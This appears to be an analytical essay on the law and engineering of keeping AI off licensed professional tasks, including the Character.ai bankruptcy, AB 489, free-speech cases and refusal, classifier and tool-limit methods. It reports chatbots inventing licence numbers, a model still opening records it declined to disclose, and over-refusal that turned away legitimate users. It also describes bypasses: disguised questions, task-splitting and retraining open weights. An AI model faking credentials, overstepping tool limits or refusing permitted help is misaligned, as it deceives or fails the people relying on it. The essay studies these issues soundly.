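Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), mentioned "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and proposed a sale under court supervision. Bankruptcy suspends most lawsuits against a company, but federal law lets a state continue to enforce its safety and licensing rules if it does not try to collect money. Pennsylvania is seeking an injunction, so it can argue that its case may continue. But an injunction would achieve little against a company that has sold its chatbots.

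Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia warned the bankruptcy court that any buyer would have to meet nine conditions. One was removing characters that pose as therapists, doctors and lawyers, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. The attorneys general attached Pennsylvania's petition and reserved the right to oppose the sale. They were concerned partly because the company had restricted minors' access voluntarily and a new owner could reverse that, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

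Rijo (2026) found in November that the company's 48-page draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The judge could still write them into the order approving the sale. On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its consumer platform, including the AI models, with a bid worth more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Disney won a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims for $20 million. Smirks and Pangs is an investment vehicle formed in November, and a hearing on 7 and 8 December will decide whether the sales go ahead (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). If they do, the characters will belong to a firm that Pennsylvania has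 not sued, and the state may have to add that firm to its case or begin again.

A chatbot can be sold with its faults intact, whereas a medical board that suspends a doctor can be fairly sure that nobody else will acquire that doctor's skills within weeks.

### Choosing a defendant when nobody intended the act

A chatbot psychiatrist called Emilie claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence, though nobody at Character Technologies decided that it should. A user wrote the character, Character Technologies' model generated the licence number, and the company's website displayed it. A prosecutor could try to blame any of the people or firms involved.

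The user who wrote the character is a poor choice of defendant. That person may be anonymous or live abroad, and may have wanted only a companion for a story. The user's description made Emilie a doctor, but the petition does not suggest that the description included a false licence number. Suing users one at a time would also be hopeless on a site with millions of characters. The exception would be someone who built a fake doctor to sell treatment, but ordinary fraud law already covers that.

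Enforcing a ban against the deployer is easier to justify than enforcing it against the developer. Whoever runs the site can search it for "psychiatry" as easily as the investigator did, remove the results and block messages that contain a licence number. The deployer also profits, in this case from a $9.99 monthly subscription. If the deployer has rented the model from another company, the developer may not know that anyone is presenting it as a psychiatrist. But the developer trained the model and may be the only one able to stop it from inventing credentials in every product built on it. Character Technologies was both developer and deployer, so Pennsylvania did not have to choose between them.

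Section 230, a federal statute, complicates enforcement by protecting websites from liability for what other people post. It would probably cover the character's description, which a user wrote. It is less likely to cover the licence number, because the company's own system produced it. Criminal penalties also pose a problem because they usually require proof of what the defendant knew or intended. A state can avoid most of that burden by seeking an injunction or a civil penalty, as long as the statute does not require intent.

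*Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, an opinion piece summarised by CLEAR, an association of professional regulators, takes a similar view. It would leave algorithms unlicensed and give the organisations that develop and deploy them for professional purposes duties such as testing for accuracy, keeping records and accepting liability for foreseeable harm. The proposal fits a company that sells an AI lawyer, but it applies less clearly to a general chatbot that gives legal advice only because a customer asks for it.

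In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court in Chicago in March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America accused OpenAI of unlicensed practice of law, abuse of process and interference with a settlement. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability benefits claim against Nippon and later wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she could not. According to the complaint, she uploaded the lawyer's message to ChatGPT, whose answer encouraged her suspicions. She then dismissed the lawyer and used ChatGPT to prepare dozens of court filings. Nippon asked for $300,000 to cover its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI called the complaint meritless.

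Here the plaintiff, Nippon, is the opponent of the person who received the advice, not a client or a regulator. Nippon has a real loss, because its lawyers had to answer every filing. In an earlier case, MillerKing, a small Illinois law firm, sued DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer", for practising law without a licence. A federal judge dismissed that case in November 2023 because the firm had not identified a lost client or any other concrete injury.

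OpenAI can answer that Dela Torre chose to file the papers, that people may represent themselves, and that judges can already punish litigants who abuse the process. A ruling for Nippon would also let insurers, landlords and debt collectors sue over the help their opponents receive, and they benefit when those opponents have none. Rhode and Ricca worried about enforcement by competitors, but enforcement by adversaries would be worse unless courts limited it to plainly baseless filings. Dela Torre herself may have the best grievance, if the advice led her to lose a competent lawyer and spend months on useless work.

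An injured user can sue whether or not the task is reserved. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that dangerous and inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. Such a claim depends on whether the advice was bad and caused the injury, not on whether giving it amounted to practising medicine. But a user can sue this way only after being hurt, and has to prove what would have happened without the chatbot.

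### Punishing the false claim

The FTC acted against DoNotPay under a general ban on deceptive business practices, without deciding whether the company had practised law. DoNotPay had called its product "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised that it could replace much of what lawyers do. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product's output matched a human lawyer's work, and had not employed lawyers to check it. The final order, issued in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and to stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

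The main weakness of the FTC's approach is that the company could go on selling legal documents. This also made the case simple, because investigators did not have to find the line between information and legal advice. They could check whether the company had test records to support an advertisement, and it had none.

California applied the same idea to health care in AB 489, in force since January 2026. State law already forbids unlicensed people from using terms that imply they hold a health care licence. AB 489 lets the licensing boards enforce this ban against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or functionality, meaning what the system does and writes. The bill also forbids any wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, a point Illinois's therapy law leaves unsettled.

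Emilie would be an easy case under AB 489. The law applies to developers and deployers, so it doesn't matter that a user wrote the character. It covers a chatbot's replies as well as advertisements, so a company can't avoid liability just by keeping its home page accurate. A single message can also prove a violation, whereas one message isn't enough to prove that a chatbot provided therapy.

A regulator could also test chatbots for violations cheaply, before anyone complains. Suppose a model invents a licence in one of every thousand conversations in which a user asks for one. An examiner who runs 3,000 such conversations has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999^3000). Software can run these tests overnight, for every popular service and after every update. The small offices that Rhode and Ricca described could never have interviewed 3,000 unlicensed advisers.

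New York's Senate passed a bill, S7263A, in May 2026 that addresses disclaimers. According to Dechert, it would prevent chatbot operators from escaping liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine, and would allow penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Whether a disclaimer is enough should probably depend on the conversation. A notice at the top of the screen should be enough when a user has asked to act out a hospital drama, but it should count for little if the user steps outside the story and asks, as the investigator did, whether the doctor is licensed in their state.

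Like Utah's disclosure rules, laws on false claims do not improve the advice a chatbot gives. To prevent bad advice, a legislature has to regulate what the chatbot tells people, which raises a constitutional question in the United States.

### Free speech and tasks made of words

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that abridge freedom of speech. Surgery is an act, and a state may reserve it without difficulty. Therapy and legal advice consist largely of words. How easily a state can defend a ban on them depends on which of three tests a court applies:

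- *Rational-basis review*: the law survives if legislators could reasonably have thought that it served a legitimate purpose.
- *Intermediate scrutiny*: the state must show that the law advances an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary.
- *Strict scrutiny*: the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail.

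Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content. Several courts had treated professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection, but the Supreme Court rejected this in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), by five votes to four. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones that oppose abortion, to post notices about state-funded abortions, and unlicensed clinics to announce that they were unlicensed. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that speech "is not unprotected merely because it is uttered by 'professionals'". California was dictating what licensed clinics said, and the Court thought their notice requirement would fail even intermediate scrutiny.

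The Court kept exceptions that let a state require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services and regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech, such as by requiring surgeons to obtain informed consent. California's notice for unlicensed clinics failed even the more lenient test for disclosures, because the state had not shown a real problem and the burden was excessive. A clinic's two-word billboard might have needed a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages. A short notice that a chatbot is not human should be much easier to defend.

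Lower courts then had to decide how to treat licensing itself. In *Brokamp v. James* (2023), a counsellor licensed in Virginia wanted to treat New Yorkers online without a New York licence. The federal appeals court for New York applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the state's requirement. It reasoned that the rule depended on whether a counsellor was treating a mental disorder, not on what the counsellor said.

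The same court extended this approach to legal advice in *Upsolve v. James*. Upsolve, a non-profit, planned to train volunteers, including a pastor in the Bronx, to help people answer debt-collection suits on a one-page form that the state provides. New York's ban on the unauthorised practice of law made the plan a crime. In 2022 a trial judge applied strict scrutiny and temporarily barred the state from prosecuting the volunteers. The appeals court set that order aside in September 2025. It agreed that the ban restricted speech, but considered it content-neutral and told the trial judge to apply intermediate scrutiny instead.

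Colorado had forbidden licensed therapists to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only conversation, challenged the law in *Chiles v. Salazar*. An appeals court treated her therapy as professional conduct and applied rational-basis review, but the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one in March 2026. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the law, when applied to talk therapy, regulated speech according to viewpoint, because a therapist could support a young client's identity but could not help the client try to change it. The lower courts therefore had to review the law far more strictly. Justice Kagan wrote separately that a viewpoint-neutral law restricting therapists' speech would raise a harder question. Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that states may regulate medical treatment even when it consists of speech.

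### What the cases imply for AI advice

After *Chiles*, it is harder for a state to defend a ban on AI therapy by arguing that the conversation is conduct rather than speech, but such a ban may still be constitutional. The Illinois Act is neutral about what a therapist should believe, and *Brokamp* suggests that courts may uphold a neutral licensing rule under intermediate scrutiny. A chatbot company would argue that strict scrutiny should apply because Illinois restricts conversations based on their subject, the user's mental health. The Supreme Court has not settled which level of scrutiny applies.

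Even under intermediate scrutiny, a state must support its rule with evidence. In *Hines v. Pardo* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a Texas rule that stopped a retired veterinarian from advising owners by email about animals he had not physically examined. The rule was viewpoint-neutral, but it failed because Texas could not show that it addressed a real harm without restricting too much speech. The enforcement record could matter in similar cases, because a state defending its ban on lay legal advice would have to explain why most officials in Rhode and Ricca's survey could recall no serious injury, and why trained nonlawyers do well in the studies that Engstrom and Knowlton collected.

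Studies of trained people don't measure the quality of a chatbot's advice, though. A state that bans AI therapy could cite the unsafe replies that models gave in written tests, but it would also have to justify banning a tested product such as Therabot. An exception for FDA-cleared products, like the one in SB 903, would help because the state could then argue that it restricts only untested systems.

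Courts also have to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected its characters' words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output as speech at that stage of the case, but allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question. The argument from users' rights seems stronger for the companies, because a person who asks a chatbot about a rash or an eviction has a recognised interest in hearing the answer, even if the chatbot has no freedom of speech.

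Rules on false credentials are easier to defend in court, since the Constitution does not protect misleading advertising. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal, because it punished the lie even where nobody was deceived for gain. A ban on every fictional doctor would face the same objection. AB 489 is more likely to survive a challenge when a board applies it to a product that offers health advice than to a story with a surgeon in it.

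The First Amendment poses little threat to rules on acts that have legal effect. Denying an insurance claim, filing a lawsuit and prescribing a drug all involve words, but each changes someone's legal position. A state can reserve these acts without restricting advice about them.

### The speech objection to licensing models

Requiring approval before a model is released raises a different objection. Lawyers call a requirement to get government permission before speaking a *prior restraint*. Courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment afterwards, because the public never hears speech that the censor blocks. A developer could argue that software is a form of expression and that a licence to release a model is a licence to publish.

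The developer's best precedent is *Bernstein v. US Department of State*. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and export rules required him to get a licence before publishing it. A federal trial court held that his source code, the version of a program that people can read, was speech. An appeals panel also ruled for him, but the government later changed its rules and the case never became binding precedent.

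Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that licensing can survive this objection. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model, because researchers communicate ideas through them. It probably does not protect the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because these instruct a computer and mean almost nothing to a human reader. Text that a person creates with the help of a model would be protected as that person's speech, but the model would have no rights of its own. Even if a court disagreed about the weights, Mark and Scher expect it to accept a licensing system with proper procedures.

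The Supreme Court set out such procedures for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Deciding quickly would be the hardest requirement for AI regulators, because examining a powerful model takes time. Mark and Scher, who favour licensing, concede that administrative procedure may be too slow to keep up with AI development. A regulator that takes six months to approve a model might lose in court because of the delay, even if its safety tests were reasonable.

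Much would also depend on what the examiners test. If they refuse a licence because outsiders can easily steal the model, or because it can break into computer networks, they are regulating a capability. But if they refuse it because they dislike the model's answers about depression or divorce, they are judging what it tells people, and the developer could cite *Chiles*.

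## Whether a general-purpose model can be kept off a task

A court can order a company to stop its chatbot from practising medicine. The company could withdraw the product, as the maker of Ash did in Illinois. Few companies would withdraw a general-purpose model, because most of its users want it for other things. They would need a way to stop the model from doing the reserved task while keeping it available for everything else.

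Developers can train a model to avoid a task, intervene in conversations as they happen, or restrict users by contract. Deployers can also limit the actions a model takes with its output, such as filing a form or sending money. Restrictions on actions are much more dependable than restrictions on what the model says.

### Facts the conversation leaves out

A user might paste an eviction notice into a chatbot, mention two months of unpaid rent and ask for a reply to the landlord. If the user is the tenant, the letter is legal advice on a real case, and some American states might treat writing it as the practice of law. But the user could also be a law student doing an exercise, a novelist working on a chapter, or a lawyer who wants a draft to correct and sign. All four could type the same words and receive the same letter. The legal difference depends on who the user is and what happens to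 the letter, and the conversation may not show either.

The chatbot could ask users whether they are licensed professionals, but a tenant in trouble has good reason to say she is a lawyer. Checking would require collecting licence numbers or identity documents from people asking about evictions and illnesses, and many would reasonably refuse.

Conversations of this kind make up a large part of chatbot use. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American adults agreed to share between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the main subject of 10.2%, more than any other subject. A second analysis, which classified every conversation and counted emotional support as health, put the share at 22%, so the share depends heavily on how health is defined. Another 7.8% involved politics, government or law. Just over half of those, or about one in 24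 of all conversations, concerned the user's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare. Over 40 million people send one every day, and in the United States seven in ten of these conversations take place outside clinic hours. KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) cites a poll by the health research group KFF in which 29% of Americans said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024.

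A rule against diagnosis would be awkward to apply to these conversations. Americans use chatbots both to diagnose themselves and to understand laboratory results, as Yam (2026) reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. One conversation can easily do both. The user may also be asking on behalf of a patient. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 Americans sent more than 40 million messages a week about healthcare for someone else, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*. A daughter and a paid carer might ask the same question about the same man, but licensing law may regulate only the carer's work.

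### Training a model to refuse

After a model's basic training, developers show it examples of good replies and reward it for replies that graders prefer. If the examples include refusals to recommend a prescription drug, the model learns to decline similar requests. The developer controls this training, but a deployer can add its own restrictions in a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Restrictions set by either method can depend on anything the text conveys, including remarks from earlier in the conversation.

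In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well system prompts confine a model to one job. They set up 21 single-purpose assistants, including one that schedules medical appointments, and told each what to answer and what to refuse. Then they asked each one questions within its job, plainly unrelated exam questions, and unrelated questions disguised to look relevant. The table gives some of the English results.

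| Model | Answered questions within its job | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The two best models show that a deployer could already confine a capable model fairly well in 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since. GPT-4o mini's caution led it to turn away about a third of the people it was supposed to help. A stricter prompt had a similar effect on another small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, raising refusals of disguised questions from 37% to 94% but cutting answers to legitimate questions from 97% to 57%.

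One failure can also lead to more. As a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused nearly every plain off-topic question, but only 53% once it had accepted a single disguised one.

Reserved tasks are harder to recognise than the off-topic questions in this test. A scheduling assistant should have little trouble telling an algebra problem from an appointment request. But patients often explain why they want an appointment and may ask whether it can wait until Tuesday, and an assistant that answers that question is performing triage. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a user of a clinical research platform asks its help feature about treatment choices. A correct answer could still breach professional rules, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

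Refusals can do serious harm too. OpenAI tells the story of Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT warned Santoso of a possible hypertensive crisis and stroke. A blood pressure reading confirmed the danger, and her mother went to hospital. OpenAI chose this story to promote its product, and one case can't show how often such warnings are wrong. But a model that declined all medical questions could not have given the warning, and one that only advised seeing a doctor might have sounded less urgent.

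People can often get around a model's refusals. They can also split a reserved task into parts that each look innocent, so the model has no reason to decline any single request.

### Removing the knowledge

A developer could instead try to make the model unable to do the task, using either of two methods that only the developer controls. It can remove documents on the subject from the training data, or train the finished model further to suppress what it has learned about it, which researchers call *unlearning*.

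These methods work by subject, but a reserved task is only one use of a subject. A model with no information about drug doses could not recommend one to a patient, but it also could not help a nurse check a calculation or warn a parent about an overdose. The exercises that therapists set also appear in self-help books, and the law that solicitors apply is public. Much of the missing information comes back if a deployer connects the model to a search engine or a user pastes in a textbook chapter.

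Removing knowledge from a model makes more sense when the knowledge is dangerous in itself and has few lawful users, as with some details of biological weapons. Most professional knowledge is harmless to possess and useful to the public, and legislatures reserve professional work because people can apply that knowledge badly.

### Screening conversations

A *classifier* is a separate program that reads a conversation and estimates how likely it is to belong to some category. The service's operator sets a threshold, and the system blocks, redirects or reports any conversation that scores above it. Operators can update a classifier without retraining the main model. They pay for the computing, and users give up some privacy, but the biggest drawback is usually that the classifier flags some lawful conversations by mistake.

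That cost depends on how common the reserved task is. Take one million conversations, of which 2%, or 20,000, are the reserved task. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It catches 19,000 and misses 1,000. But 5% of the other 980,000 conversations is 49,000, so only 19,000 of its 68,000 flags, about 28%, are right. In general, the share of correct flags is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f),

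where p is the share of conversations that are the reserved task, s is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of lawful conversations that it flags. The table shows the effect of a rarer task and a better classifier.

| Reserved task | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Reserved conversations caught | Lawful conversations blocked | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
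| 2% | 95% | 5% | 19,000 | 49,000 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 2% | 99% | 0.5% | 19,800 | 4,900 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.5% | 990 | 4,995 | 17% |

Reducing wrongful flags matters much more here than catching the last few violations. For the rarer task, a classifier that catches 99% of violations would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 9,000 lawful conversations for 90% of its flags to be correct.

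Even a small error rate also affects many people on a popular service. If each of the 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day had one lawful conversation, a 5% error rate would block two million of those conversations.

Some users would be wrongly flagged more often than others. A classifier for medical advice will seldom flag a request for a cake recipe, but it may flag most questions from nursing students, worried parents and doctors. An average error rate therefore understates how often the classifier wrongly flags the people with the best reasons to ask. Training a classifier also requires correctly labelled examples, and lawyers themselves disagree about which conversations count as legal advice. Better AI can misread fewer requests, but it cannot determine that a user is a nurse when that information is missing.

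Operators can reduce the harm from mistaken flags by responding more gently than with a block. When a request is flagged, they might ask the user who the advice is for or add a crisis line number to the answer. They can then tolerate many more mistakes. These responses also let the reserved task continue, which may be good policy but does not comply with a ban.

### Terms of use and disclaimers

The easiest way to try to keep a general-purpose model off a task is to prohibit that use by contract. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred users from seeking "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that users bear some responsibility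 for understanding that a chatbot is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser".

The wording is close to the legal boundary, because it depends on whether a professional is involved. But the company would need something besides the contract to find out whether a user had a lawyer. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* reports that ChatGPT went on answering legal and medical questions as before, and describes the change as essentially an attempt to limit liability. The EU AI Act likewise gives legal weight to a developer's written exclusion of a use, even if the model still performs the excluded task when asked.

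OpenAI's products make the exclusion in its terms hard to take at face value. In January 2026 the company introduced ChatGPT Health and said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). In July it launched Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for users' medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026). A lawsuit had sought to block the launch a day earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block it* (2026). A company that invites people to upload their medical records should expect them to ask for advice about those records. The terms may still help OpenAI in a dispute with a user, but a regulator should give them little weight as evidence that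 the model stays off the task.

A disclaimer in the reply reaches the user at a better moment than a contract does, but models have largely stopped giving them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked successive models 500 real medical questions, three times each, and searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional. The share of answers containing one fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025, and two of the models tested in 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never gave one.

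The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor, which many readers would take as a warning. They also tested the models through the developer interface, so they would have missed any notice that a consumer app displays around the conversation.

The early disclaimers were poorly matched to danger. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but to only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions. For medical images, the more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers. That could mean developers dropped warnings as they became less necessary, or that users now see the fewest warnings from the models they are most likely to believe. The study did not test whether a disclaimer changes what patients do. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every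 medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting them would be essential because people soon stop reading a notice that never changes.

### Limits on tools, accounts and payment

A language model on its own produces only text. To book an appointment or file a document, it needs tools, which are connections to other software, and the deployer decides which ones to provide. A tenants' advice service could let a model draft a defence to an eviction claim but give it no login for the court's filing system. The model then cannot file the defence, whatever a user gets it to write.

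This kind of limit depends on simple facts, such as a web address, an account, a type of form or a sum of money, which ordinary code can check without interpreting the conversation. *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a guide to AI that operates a web browser, recommends leaving safety decisions to such code. For example, if an agent copies customer records into the sales program Salesforce, the surrounding software should let it reach only the two sites it needs.

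Deployers have to restrict a model's tools to keep it off a task, because refusal training is a poor substitute. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested models in roles such as legal research assistant and drug-safety assistant, with access to case files or clinical databases, and found that safe behaviour in conversation does not carry over to safe use of tools. A model might decline to disclose a record and still open it.

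Limiting an agent's access takes engineering work and makes the agent less useful. An agent that can reach only two sites fails when the job needs a third, so customers will press for wider access. A deployer paid for each completed job has a financial reason to agree. The limit also applies only within the deployer's system. A tenant can still copy a defence the agent drafted and file it herself, which the law usually allows.

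### The case for specialised systems

If a general model is so hard to confine, a government could favour systems that do only one thing. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who criticised the EU AI Act for its treatment of specialised AI, make the broader case for such systems. They begin by arguing that narrow work does not bore or injure machines as it does people, so the usual objection to it does not apply.

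The strongest argument for limiting an AI system to a stated function comes from engineering. Designers of complex systems divide them into modules, each with a defined function, so that they can test and replace one without disturbing the rest. They also give each module only the access it needs, which limits the damage if somebody corrupts it. An AI model that only has to turn an input into an output should not be able to reach the internet, a user's files or a webcam. A regulator can also test a system against its stated function.

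The security argument is less certain. El-Mhamdi and colleagues contend that models with more parameters, trained on more varied data, give attackers more opportunities to corrupt them or extract private information. That may be right, but size does not make a model worse at staying on its task. When Lei and colleagues tested the Qwen-3 family, the largest model refused 99% of plain off-topic questions, while the two smallest refused fewer than 40%. Those small models were also general-purpose, so a small model trained for one job might do better.

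El-Mhamdi and colleagues also draw on economics and history. Adam Smith's pin factory made more pins because each worker did one step, and company towns, where the employer also ran the shops and schools, did not last. These comparisons are suggestive at best. Smith's workers got faster by repeating one motion, but a language model that learns many tasks may do each one better because it learned the others.

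El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that point in part. Under a statistical result known as Stein's paradox, estimating three or more quantities together can reduce the total expected error, even if the quantities are unrelated. They reply that joint learning may need far more computation and that the result assumes all the data are safe to learn from, which web data are not. Both replies are fair, but a patient might still prefer a more accurate general system to a safe narrow one.

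A more basic difficulty is that a task can be defined as broadly as "legal work" or as narrowly as "replies to eviction notices". Many tasks are also hard to describe exactly. Nobody has written a complete specification of a good translation, let alone of good therapy. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that where people cannot specify the right answer, they should specify who decides it and how, as constitutions do for criminal punishment. That is sensible, but it gives up the precision that made specialised systems attractive.

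Under the proposal, a system also counts as specialised if it offers outsiders few services, however complex it is inside. A debt-recovery service built on a general model can therefore qualify. This makes the proposal more practical, because a deployer can sell a narrow product without training a narrow model. But the general model remains available elsewhere, so a rule favouring specialised products will not stop people from asking a general chatbot for the same help.

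### Open-weight models

Everything so far assumes that a company runs the model. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. The developer can train the model to refuse a task, but anyone who downloads it can retrain it to comply, and no classifier runs unless they install one. The developer cannot suspend an account, correct faults in copies that people already have, or recall a version that a court has found unlawful. Wang and colleagues add that these models are available in every country at once, including those where the original training might have been illegal.

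Open-weight models were also harder to confine. On Lei and colleagues' combined score, the two best closed models reached 97 out of 100, while the strongest open-weight model in their main comparison reached 80. A stricter prompt can partly fix this, but only an owner who wants the restriction will add one. Such a prompt raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85% and barely affected its answers to legitimate ones.

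Open weights have advantages in the same professions. A clinic can run a model on its own machines without sending patients' records to an outside company, and researchers can examine a model that will not change without notice. A ban on publishing weights would remove these benefits to prevent conversations that people can also have with commercial chatbots.

Task bans can still be enforced against a business that offers therapy through an open-weight model, because it is as easy to sue as any other deployer. They do not cover a person who runs the model at home and asks about their own depression, and most licensing laws were never meant to stop people from treating or representing themselves. If the large services blocked a task completely, some users would move to open-weight models with fewer safeguards. How many moved would depend on how easy those models were to install, and most people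 would probably give up or look for a human.

### Stopping the act

Some reserved tasks take effect only when another institution accepts them. A prescription is of little use until a pharmacist fills it, and a legal claim does not begin until a court issues it. The institution can check the act at that point without knowing what anyone typed into a chatbot, so the check works equally well whether the model is commercial or runs on a home computer.

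Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators look for such obstacles at every step that leads to a harm. Their example is a biological weapon, which requires materials, equipment and a laboratory as well as an idea. Regulators should ask which obstacles the existing law relies on and whether AI is weakening them, and the same questions apply to the professions.

| Act | Who can check it | What the check would miss |
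|---|---|---|
| Filing a claim on someone else's behalf | The court | People who file AI-written papers in their own cases |
| Prescribing a drug | The pharmacist | Advice to stop taking a drug |
| Denying an insurance claim | The insurer's claims system | A doctor who approves denials without reading them |
| Paying out a client's money | The bank | Bad advice that the client then follows |

The checks on filing and prescribing are strongest, because courts and pharmacists are independent of the company that deploys the AI. An insurer runs its own claims system and may save money when the check is weak, so a regulator would have to inspect the system's records. In every case the check confirms only that an authorised person's credentials are attached, so it has the same weakness as human sign-off. Institutions could limit the number of daily approvals per credential.

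These controls also allow helpful conversations. A patient can ask a chatbot whether a drug might suit her and take the answer to a doctor, who decides whether to prescribe it. A legislature can therefore reserve filing, prescribing, paying and denying with some confidence that the rule will hold, even if models discuss these subjects with anyone.

Therapy, most legal advice and diagnosis are complete when the user reads the reply, so no court, pharmacist or bank can block the reply before it takes effect. A ban on these tasks has to rely on refusals, classifiers and the good faith of whoever runs the model.

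## Licensing AI for a defined scope of practice

Pharmacists check who authorised a prescription, so a state can let an AI system prescribe by telling pharmacists which system's prescriptions to accept. Utah did this in January 2026, when Doctronic's software began handling prescription renewals under a waiver that works much like a temporary licence with a defined scope.

Researchers, a think tank and some state legislators now want permanent licences for clinical AI, modelled on those of doctors and nurses. They argue that device regulation is a poor fit for general-purpose AI.

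### What device review misses

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) points out that the FDA reviews software for its intended use, and that most of the AI tools it has cleared do narrow, well-defined jobs. A general model is harder to test and may have several makers. One company may have built the model, a second fine-tuned it and a third added plug-ins, and no clear rule determines which of them is responsible for the result, according to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

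Like wellness products, some software that supports doctors' decisions escapes device review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes it from the definition of a device, and on 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on such tools. According to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026), many generative tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without the FDA vetting that the old policy would probably have required. In 2025, *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, from the think tank AEI, raised the opposite concern, that the agency might automatically class complex AI as a device, whatever its intended use.

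In April 2026 Eric Bressman, a physician and researcher at Penn, wrote that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI model. UpDoc's diabetes app, which the FDA cleared four months earlier, is only a partial exception because its language model does not set the dose.

### A clinician's licence for software

Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra propose to treat such models as practitioners. Their scheme, as Penn LDI sets it out, follows the career of a doctor or nurse practitioner:

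1. *Examination.* The model takes tests of defined competencies, an AI version of the national board examinations.
2. *Supervised trial.* Accredited health systems with AI expertise use it under supervision, as hospitals do with newly qualified doctors.
3. *Scope.* The licence lists the functions the model may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. It might cover routine blood tests in adults, for example, with a doctor confirming any abnormal result.
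4. *Local permission.* Each hospital's AI committee decides which of the licensed functions to use, monitors quality and can switch the model off.
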